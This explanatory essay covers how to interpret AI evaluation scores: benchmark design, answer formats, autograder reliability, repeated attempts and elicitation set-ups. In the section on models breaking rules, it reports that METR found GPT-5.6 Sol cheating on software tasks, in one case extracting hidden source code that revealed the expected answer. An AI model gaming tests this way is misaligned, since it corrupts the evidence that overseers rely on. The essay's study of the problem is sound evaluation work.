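Another part of *LABBench2* shows how an altered item can fail to separate retrieval from reasoning. In its protocol questions, a specialist introduces an error into a laboratory procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, describes the bad result it would cause and asks the model to find the mistake. These questions seem to test reasoning, but many of the procedures come from public collections, and a model that remembers the published version can spot the change without understanding why it matters.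 Some of the procedures are unpublished, so a model can't rely on memory of a published version. Separate scores for published and unpublished procedures would show how much that memory helps.

### Sub-scores by skill

The simplest way to report the mix without releasing any items is to group them by skill and publish a score for each group. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, had separate sub-tests for finding answers in the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, handling DNA sequences, finding faults in protocols and planning cloning experiments. *LABBench2* keeps that division and adds to it. These are some of its sub-tests:

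| Sub-test | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | 168 | Find a paper and answer from its full text |
| DbQA2 | 86 | Find specific information in a scientific database |
| FigQA2, image only | 101 | Read a figure it has been given |
| SourceQuality | 150 | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review |
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | Find the error that explains a failed experiment |

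The method of bounds shows how much information separate scores add. ProtocolQA2, which tests fault-finding, makes up 6.5% of the 1,912 tasks. If Laurent and colleagues had published only a total score, any total from 6.5% to 93.5% would have been compatible with any fault-finding score from 0% to 100%.

A sub-test's combined score can also hide weak points, as Laurent and colleagues warn about the sequence questions in *LABBench2*. These questions come in 20 types. Models did worst on those that require picking out a particular stretch of a longer sequence, and better on those about the whole sequence.

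Sub-scores on a short test have wide margins of error. Suppose 13 of 33 questions need reasoning and a model solves 7 of those 13, or 54%. The 95% interval runs from about 29% to 77%. This sub-score is still more informative than the total alone, because a total of 20 correct answers could include anywhere from 0 to 13 of the reasoning questions.

Sub-scores can also mislead when the evaluator mislabels the skill a test measures. Developers often report results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as evidence of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that its difficulty comes mainly from the expert knowledge it requires. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge than the full set but, if anything, slightly less reasoning. A developer that listed GPQA under "reasoning" would therefore be crediting its model with reasoning for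 a score that mainly reflects knowledge.

### Demand profiles

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates every test item on 18 scales instead of relying on the label the test's maker chose. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two rate how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. The guide to each scale describes every level and gives three example questions per level.

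GPT-4o applied the guides to all 16,108 items, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and agreed on the levels. The average agreement between their levels and GPT-4o's was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. There were some odd exceptions, such as a basic question about the results of fertilisation, where the people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

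For each scale, Zhou and colleagues then plot the model's success rate against the demand level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on about 3,800 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the benchmark contained many more level-5 items, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

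Finally, they train a simple statistical model to predict whether a particular AI model will answer an item correctly, using the item's ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess. They score the predictions with the AUROC, the probability that an item the AI model solved received a higher predicted chance of success than an item it failed. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they make predictions from a numerical summary of each question's words and with a language model they trained for the task.

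| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, 0.882, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.852.

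The bottom row of the table is the relevant row for a hidden test, because its items are new to the method. The predictions in that row are useful but far from certain, and they were weaker for the reasoning models, at 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of items and a shortage of very hard ones. Because o1 already answered 84% of the collection correctly, the collection would need harder items to measure the models of 2026 well.

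The ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. One DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The same model scores close to 100% on a popular set of school problems. All three sets are labelled "reasoning", but they demand different levels of it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that studies arguing that AI can reason and studies arguing that it can't are each partly right. A reader of summary results therefore needs to know what level of reasoning a test requires.

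In a supplementary comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced their 18 scales with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from education that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. In the two harder settings, the taxonomy's AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.58, compared with 0.81 and 0.75 for the scales. A plain difficulty rating reached 0.70 in both. Where an item falls between recall and reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will solve it. The distinction matters more for deciding what a correct answer implies about risk.

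An evaluator could rate a private test in this way and publish the ratings, identifying the items only by number. From the eighteen ratings per item, readers could learn what kind of difficulty it poses but little about its content. Sending hazardous questions to GPT-4o would expose them to OpenAI, but an evaluator could run DeepSeek-V3 on its own computers instead, and Zhou and colleagues found only minor differences when they used it. Outsiders could then predict the tested model's score from its results on public items and compare the prediction with the reported score. On a test of 33 questions, only a large discrepancy would be worth investigating. It might result from contamination or from a weak effort to elicit the model's abilities.

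### When one model recalls what another works out

A natural objection is that whether an item requires reasoning depends on the model. One model may have memorised the boiling point of water on Everest, while another has to calculate it. If so, a profile of the test can't show whether a given model recalled or reasoned, and the same published profile would describe recall in one model's report and reasoning in another's.

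ADeLe's proponents reply that the ratings describe the item, not the model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines them as the requirements "a fully competent solver must satisfy to produce a correct answer", so they don't change when a new model takes the test. The scale for unusualness is meant to deal with memorisation, since a model is more likely to have seen a common item. If a model succeeds on common items but fails on unusual ones with the same reasoning demands, it has probably memorised the common ones.

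This reply works for describing tests, but only partly for interpreting scores. GPT-4o can estimate how common a question is in general, but it has no access to another developer's training data. A private question that looks unusual may be very familiar to a model whose developer wrote the question and trained the model on it. The ratings therefore describe what the test requires of a model that hasn't seen the questions before, and the reader still needs a reason to believe that the tested model hadn't seen them.

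Reading the model's working helps, but it isn't conclusive. On the geometry problem with the faulty key, Claude Opus 4.6's working contradicted its final answer. The working alone would have looked like reasoning, and someone who saw only the answer might have blamed bad arithmetic. The evaluator of a hidden test can run a better check by altering its own items, testing the model again and publishing both scores.

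## Were the tasks open-ended or precise, and how were they graded?

An evaluator can pose the same reasoning problem as a four-option multiple-choice question or as a request for a two-page plan, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other. Model reports often call the second kind "open-ended", but that term can refer to three properties of a task.

Tasks differ in how open their instructions are. "Which of these four oven temperatures suits a sourdough loaf?" specifies the problem, while "Help this bakery waste less flour" leaves the solver to work out what the problem is. Tasks also differ in how definite their success criteria are, which depends on how often competent markers would agree that an answer succeeds. The answer may need only one sentence saying that the dough should rise for longer, or it may need a full schedule with weights and times.

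How open-ended a task is doesn't determine how clear its grading criterion is. A capture-the-flag challenge lets the solver attack in any way it likes, but the solver succeeds only if it finds a hidden string of text. A request for one paragraph on why bread rises is precise, yet graders can disagree about what the paragraph must contain.

Questions described as "open-ended" may still be precise. For the o3 model report, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, the fault-finding part of LAB-Bench, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic" (quoted by McCaslin and colleagues). Each question is still about what went wrong in a given procedure and has a fairly definite answer. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the change clearly. The Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports also include ProtocolQA, but apparently as multiple choice, so their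 scores are not directly comparable with o3's.

### Choosing one option

In a single-choice test, the model picks one of k options. If it knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is A = K + (1 − K)/k, which gives

K = (kA − 1)/(k − 1).

Corrected for random guessing, a score of 60% on questions with four options corresponds to knowing (4 × 0.6 − 1)/3, or about 47%, of the answers. With ten options, it corresponds to knowing about 56%.

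Models rarely guess at random among all the options. A hypothetical model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of the four options will score about 50%, and the formula that corrects for guessing will then give the false result that it knows a third of them.

The options can also give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it was right 41% of the time, against 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to spot. A model taking the test normally could use these clues, but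 won't necessarily do so.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without multiple-choice options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options before they started reasoning. Guessing explains only part of this. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly without options. Guessing at random among four options on the questions it missed would raise that to 83%, but nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

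Some of the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores may come from the marking, because Raman and colleagues checked free answers with a fixed program that could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Chandak and colleagues used people and AI models to mark free answers, and still found that scores fell by over 20% without the options on 126 GPQA Diamond questions that have a single correct answer. The best model reached only 60% without the options.

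A reader can correct a published multiple-choice score for guessing, but no formula can correct for the help the model got from seeing the options. An evaluator can reduce that help by making the model reason before showing it the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores obtained this way were a good proxy for free-answer scores, at least for models that could be made to choose without further reasoning.

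### Choosing every correct statement

In a multiple-response test, the model has to pick out all the correct statements in a list. If there are five statements and each can be true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a blind guess is entirely correct about 3% of the time.

The choice between these two formats changed how o3 compared with the older o1 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a single-choice form of the test in the o3 report, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio then published the test and recommended the multiple-response form. Reed and colleagues recount that when SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

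Readers of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting. Correcting for guesses would not have changed that conclusion, since it lowers both scores by the same amount. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have saturated, which is plausible, although 59% is an odd score for a test to saturate at unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or had more than one defensible answer. Other differences may have contributed. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have prompted the models differently.

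The multiple-response format also magnifies differences between models, because a model must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. If every question had five statements and the models judged each one independently, o3's score of 44% would mean that it judged about 85% of statements correctly (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), and o1's score of 35% would mean about 81%. o3's lead of nine points per question would then come from a lead of about four points per statement.

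Anthropic used the multiple-response form for Claude Opus 4, so its result isn't comparable with o3's 59%. Google DeepMind used single choice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the available human scores come from the multiple-response form.

### Short answers

A short-answer question has no options, but it still has a definite criterion: whether the response matches a reference answer. Autograders are good at checking this. Chandak and colleagues took hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and measured how well several methods agreed with the true marks for one model's free-form answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

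| How the evaluator tested and marked the model | Agreement with true marks (π) |
|---|---|
| Model picks one of the options | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Free answer, large autograder without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Free answer, small autograder with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Free answer, large autograder with the reference answer | 0.98 |

The small autograder has 1.7 billion parameters and the large one 671 billion, so the reference answer mattered far more than model size. On two other benchmarks, when leading models graded without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

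The second row is a reason for caution about multiple-response tests, which also require judging statements one by one. The tested model scored about 50% when it judged each option separately, close to its 52% with free answers, but it often got different questions right under the two methods. A format can therefore give an accurate total score without reliably showing which problems the model can solve.

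*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports similarly high autograder accuracy on short factual answers, with 98% to 100% agreement with a human annotator. The autograder is instructed to fail a response such as "X or Y" unless both candidates are correct. Without such a rule, a model could earn marks by hedging. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could fool their autograders with vague or multiple answers.

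Many multiple-choice questions don't work as short-answer questions. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs because they were unclear without the options or had several correct answers. An evaluator that converts a private test to short answers may therefore change its mix of subjects as well as its format.

### Long answers and rubrics

To grade an answer of several paragraphs, a marker needs a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many marks each element is worth. The score can depend as much on how the marks are added up as on the answers. Suppose a model writes ten-step baking procedures and gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the rubric gives one mark per correct step, the model scores 90%. If it gives credit only when all ten steps are correct, because one wrong step ruins the loaf, the model scores 0.9¹⁰, or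 about 35%. When a summary gives only "accuracy", readers can't tell which scoring rule was used.

A rubric can also be too rigid, which can make a capable model look weak. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of rejecting an answer because it uses alternative units. Outsiders can judge such risks better if the evaluator discloses who wrote the rubric and whether other experts checked it.

Expert markers are usually the most credible, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. The evaluator can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

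κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer. The same formula can compare an autograder with a person. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that an autograder and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The autograder passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans 72.0%, so chance agreement would be 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 55%. That gives a kappa of 0.74, which usually counts as substantial agreement.

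The autograder nevertheless understated GPT-4o's score by ten points, because nearly all its errors were in the same direction. It failed answers that were correct but not very specific. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 was a more lenient grader than the human raters. It gave the chatbot's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while the humans gave 1.24, a difference of ten points on a percentage scale. Agreement between them was also low, with a kappa of 0.14. In a misuse test, harsh marking makes a model look safer than it is, and lenient marking makes it look more dangerous. A report should therefore give each grader's average mark as well as their agreement.

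A summary that reports agreement between graders should name the statistic used. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), an autograder and an expert each marked 100 answers from 0 to 5. Their agreement was 0.66 by weighted kappa, which gives some credit for near misses, but 0.82 by ordinary correlation. Correlation only measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so an autograder that gave every answer one mark more than the expert did would still have a perfect correlation.

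### How far to trust an autograder

Two studies from the research organisation RAND most closely resemble the biology tests in model reports. In one, Persaud, Lee and colleagues built an automated grader for written laboratory procedures (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025). In preliminary checks it graded as well as human experts, though they say firm conclusions need a more rigorous study.

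*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up an autograder on four collections of human-graded responses, including responses to 48 long-form biology questions. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the marking scale compared with baseline autograders. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

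For biology, those people were three research assistants with no more than introductory college courses, though the work normally takes a specialist with a doctorate. The biology answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a leading model.

Evidence from other subjects supports that concern. On German law problems, *BenGER* (2026) found that the autograder's average mark was almost identical to that of human reviewers who marked blind. But the correlation between their marks for reaching the correct result was 0.76 on answers written by people and 0.62 on answers written by AI models. An evaluator who validates an autograder on human answers may therefore overestimate how well it marks a model's answers. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that most AI graders in a bioinformatics course were much more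 generous than teaching assistants on difficult questions, which matter most in a test for expert-level ability.

Dev and colleagues list other known biases of autograders: they favour longer answers, they favour their own model's output, and their marks are sensitive to the order in which answers appear. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that an autograder can recognise answers from its own model family and give them higher marks. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another should therefore check the marks against those of an outside grader.

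Newer models are better at marking. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two Gemini 3 models marked two computer-science exams about as accurately as human graders. But the models ranked differently on the two exams, and the study recommends checking an autograder on the exam it will mark. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, found that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement with people the most, and that validation is often limited.

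Checking one autograder against another gives weaker evidence of its accuracy than checking it against experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split, but the models followed the majority reading. Similarly, if a minority of biologists thinks an unusual procedure would work, a panel of autograders might unanimously reject it.

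### Tasks carried out with tools

A model with tools can act on its answer, for example by running code or placing an order. The evaluator can grade the final outcome, the record of what the model did, or both. Grading a capture-the-flag challenge by its outcome is simple and leaves almost no room for lucky guesses, but a model that completes nine out of ten steps gets the same grade as one that completes none.

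Dev and colleagues used a set of tasks, still under development at RAND, in which a model has to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. Biologists with doctorates read the logs and marked each run from 0 to 6. Such a scale captures partial progress, but its average is hard to interpret. An average of 3 could mean that half the runs succeeded completely and the other half scored 0, or that every run stopped halfway. The first result is much more worrying in a misuse test. Reporting the number of complete successes separately would distinguish the two.

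### Realism against clear marking

Open-ended questions and tasks with tools are closer to real use than multiple choice, because people who ask a model for help don't supply four possible answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that some evaluators want to move away from multiple choice for this reason. However, open-ended answers require a more complicated rubric, and marking them is more subjective.

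A more realistic test also isn't necessarily harder. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some test designers have found multiple-response questions more difficult than open-ended ones, because in an open-ended answer a model can make up for limited knowledge with good writing. A well-organised procedure that covers every heading in the rubric may earn most of the marks even if a crucial quantity is wrong. Multiple-response questions prevent this, but they don't show whether the model could have produced the procedure.

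The best solution is probably to report both multiple-choice results and autograded free answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest this because a high score on the free answers alone would be suspicious. Reporting both also helps identify models that do well with options and badly without them, which can recognise good advice but may not be able to give it.

### When the summary gives only the format, or not even that

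If a reader knows only that a test was single choice, a low score is more informative than a high one. The options make the questions easier, so a model that scores close to what guessing would achieve probably couldn't produce the answers without them, if it was trying and didn't refuse. A high score shows that the model can recognise correct answers, but not how much the options helped.

On a long-form test, a high score is better evidence of useful ability if the rubric required specific, correct details. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the knowledge, the rubric may be too rigid, or the model may have given a short summary because nobody told it how much detail to include.

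If a summary omits the test format, readers can't tell what a score of 60% means. On a four-option test, the model might know 47% of the answers and guess the rest. On a test where each question requires judging five statements correctly, it might judge about 90% of the statements correctly. On a long-form test, six in ten answers might be fully usable, or every answer might have earned 60% of the marks and none might be usable.

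You can't tell from a test's name whether its questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test show, but other details may help. If the developer mentions expert markers or an autograder, at least some of the questions probably required written answers. A very low score can also be evidence against a multiple-choice format. On a test of 50 four-option questions, blind guessing would produce five or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time, so a score of 10% suggests a different format or many refusals.

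Comparing two models on the same test avoids some of these problems because both faced the same format, but their ranking may still depend on that format. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the rankings of several models changed.

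## How was the model run during the test?

Rankings also depend on how the evaluator ran each model. In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that both of its new models did worse than an older one on a suite of scaled-down AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355. Anthropic was still investigating, but noted that it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for Sonnet 3.7, which might explain some of the gap.

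All three scores were below 0.6, the level under which Anthropic rules out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If Opus 4 is at least as good at these tasks as Sonnet 3.7, unsuitable prompts and settings lowered its score by at least 0.085. For its true score to be 0.6, they would have had to lower it by 0.245, nearly three times as much. Changes to the set-up have moved other scores by more than that.

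A score describes a model together with its set-up: the model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and rule for combining the attempts.

### Model version and safeguards

Developers test several snapshots of a model while they train it, and the tested one may not be the one they release. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model had to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The results overview in the Opus 4 card gives Sonnet 4 a score of about 1, the threshold. According to the detailed section, Sonnet 4's highest score was 0.35, and an earlier snapshot reached the threshold. Testing an earlier snapshot can also understate the final model's capability. In a trial of how much Sonnet 4 helps people with a planning task, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the final model.

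Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model, from March and May 2025. Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version. For biology and AI research, it relied on the March results and said they made it confident that the May version was also unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

When one is available, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals can hide a model's knowledge. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). Results without safeguards better indicate what someone could do after getting around them.

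### Prompts, tools and room to work

A case from 2024 shows how much the set-up can change a score. Meta published a set of security tests, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded that language models had "a ways to go" before doing well on them. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test conditions were unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole program and had to give a single answer, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything first.

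They reran two categories of the tests with a system that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run its own scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on one of the categories:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools, one attempt | 0.71 |
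| Reasoning and tools, best of 10 attempts | 1.00 |

Extra attempts with the old prompt helped only a little and produced only partial solutions. Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at about 0.50. Most of the gain came from letting the model work as a human researcher would.

The benefit was much smaller for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's single-attempt score rose only from 0.01 to 0.04, apparently because the model struggled to use the tools. Small models also did poorly partly because the prompt didn't mention that the task involved finding a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the best-of-20 score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

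The models are long out of date, and Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter in daily security work. But Meta drew a conclusion about the models' abilities that its results could not support.

Set-up matters less on some tests. Epoch AI ran eight models from different companies on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, and compared its results with the developers' own scores. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. A model needs no tools to answer a multiple-choice question, and few things can go wrong in the process. Set-up can change the outcome far more on tasks with many steps.

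### What repeated attempts do to a score

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of failing 30 times in a row. It therefore has about a 96% chance of solving the task at least once in 30 attempts.

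| Success rate on one attempt | At least once in 10 | At least once in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Putting the model's average success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k usually overestimates pass@k, because some tasks are much harder for the model than others. The model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every attempt and often misreads the question in the same way, so after one failure it is more likely to fail that task again.

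Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% on a test. If it has a 10% chance of solving each task, its pass@30 is 96%. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@30 is just under 50%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@30 is 10%, because extra attempts don't help. A reader who knows only the average can't tell which of these cases is closest. Pass@30 alone doesn't reveal the average either, since a pass@30 of 96% could come from a model that nearly always succeeds or from one that fails 90% of the time.

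Glazunov and Brand's results show that extra attempts help less when some challenges are harder for the model than others. On the corrected version of their second category of tests, GPT-4 Turbo with tools solved 32% of the challenges with one attempt at each. If every challenge had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 98% with ten attempts. It actually solved 51% with ten attempts and 55% with 20.

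### Mean, most frequent answer or best run

An evaluator with several attempts per item still has to turn them into one score, and that score depends on the method. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Over 32 attempts, its mean score would be about 0.1. If the evaluator marked only the most frequent answer, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-6, the model would almost certainly score 0. If the evaluator counted the best of the 32 attempts, the model would be right 97% of the time.

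Taking the most frequent answer from several attempts, called a majority vote, helps when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. In the comparison table of Google's model card, xAI's Grok 3 scores 77.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition with one attempt and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

The best run is the right measure if the user can recognise success. A hacker knows whether a program has crashed, and an engineer can time two versions of some code and keep the faster one. In biology, it may take weeks of laboratory work to find out which of 30 suggestions is correct. Anthropic preferred the mean on SecureBio's creative biology questions because, it argued, an adversary could not tell which answers were correct. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, while taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have given 0.81. Anthropic's argument is good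 for a novice working alone, but weaker for a specialist who could discard most of the bad answers on sight.

Google DeepMind's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, show how much the number of attempts can matter. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on single attempts, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The summary table in Google's model card gives the average as 0.73 and doesn't mention the number of attempts. In its later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the best agent solutions scored between 50% and 125% as much as the best expert-written ones. A reader could conclude from the first score that the model could barely do the work, and from the technical report that it sometimes beat the experts. Since the results of these tasks are measurable, the score with several attempts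 is probably closer to what a research team would get from the model, if it could afford the extra runs.

Time budgets have a similar effect. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) compared AI agents of the time with human experts. The agents did better when both had two hours per task, but the humans were narrowly ahead when both had eight. When both had a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent.

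Anthropic uses different scoring rules even within one suite of AI research tasks. For a task on speeding up low-level code, it reports Opus 4's best run, a 72.65-fold speedup. For a task on speeding up the training of a small language model, the threshold was an average speedup of four times. Opus 4 averaged 2.993 and Sonnet 4 averaged 1.875, so both fell short, though each model's best run was above four. Anthropic followed its own rule here, but anyone trying to speed up training would keep the fastest program. The average helps measure reliability and cost, while the best run comes closer to showing whether the model can match the expert at all.

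A threshold can also apply to the share of runs that succeed. On a task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file, a run succeeds if it scores at least 80%. Opus 4's median score was 76.2%, but 15 of its 46 runs (about 33%) succeeded, so it passed the threshold Anthropic had set at 20% of runs.

### When the model breaks the rules

Evaluators also have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed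 the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, so the ranking depends on the scoring rule.

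None of the three rules is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for exploiting a flaw in the test rather than doing the task. Leaving the run out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

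METR adds that the prompt and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore get a different time horizon for the same model, even with the same scoring rule.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that completes a task legitimately has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt, too few tools or too small a budget. People therefore usually read a capability score as a lower bound. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Someone may also find a better set-up after the developer has released the model and published its score.

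Evaluators sometimes train the model further on examples of people doing the task, but even elicitation this intensive can miss an ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that the model might do better with a strategy no human would use, or might need more examples than the evaluator has.

Lower bounds don't support comparisons. If Sonnet 3.7 can score at least 0.440 on Anthropic's research tasks and Opus 4 at least 0.355, either model could be better. To compare them, readers need some assurance that the evaluator put similar effort into both.

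A score can also overstate ability, in several ways:

- **Shortcuts in the test.** Glazunov and Brand found that some of Meta's challenges had a much easier solution that nobody had intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.
- **Answers that already exist.** On some computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling it, when the tests were meant to measure long-term reasoning and the use of tools.
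- **Tuning on the test itself.** Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 33 questions, and the model's true success rate with each is 50%. If chance affected each prompt's result independently, the best prompt would score about 22 out of 33, or 67%. The real effect is usually smaller, because the questions are the same each time, but it always favours the reported score.
- **Help that users won't have.** Specialists with custom tools may get more out of a model than a novice could. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their expertise and their access to computing power.

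The last of these overstates only what a particular user could do with the model, while the others overstate the model's ability itself. If a summary doesn't mention checks for shortcuts or the use of separate questions for tuning, the model's ability may be lower than a high score suggests.

### What evaluators should record

In an example protocol, METR (2024) tells evaluators to do elicitation on one set of tasks and then run the model on another, with a suitable token budget and number of runs for each task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how long it can work. In its 2025 protocol, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't. Negative results are useful to outsiders too, because a score that didn't rise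 despite many serious attempts to raise it is better evidence of a real limit.

The most detailed guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* of July 2026. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the network. Their guidance builds on a draft from the US standards agency, for which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments in January 2026. The network asks evaluators to record, among other things:

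- the model version and the company serving it, since some providers compress a model or shorten the text it can handle
- the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, and the reasoning effort
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempt to bypass them
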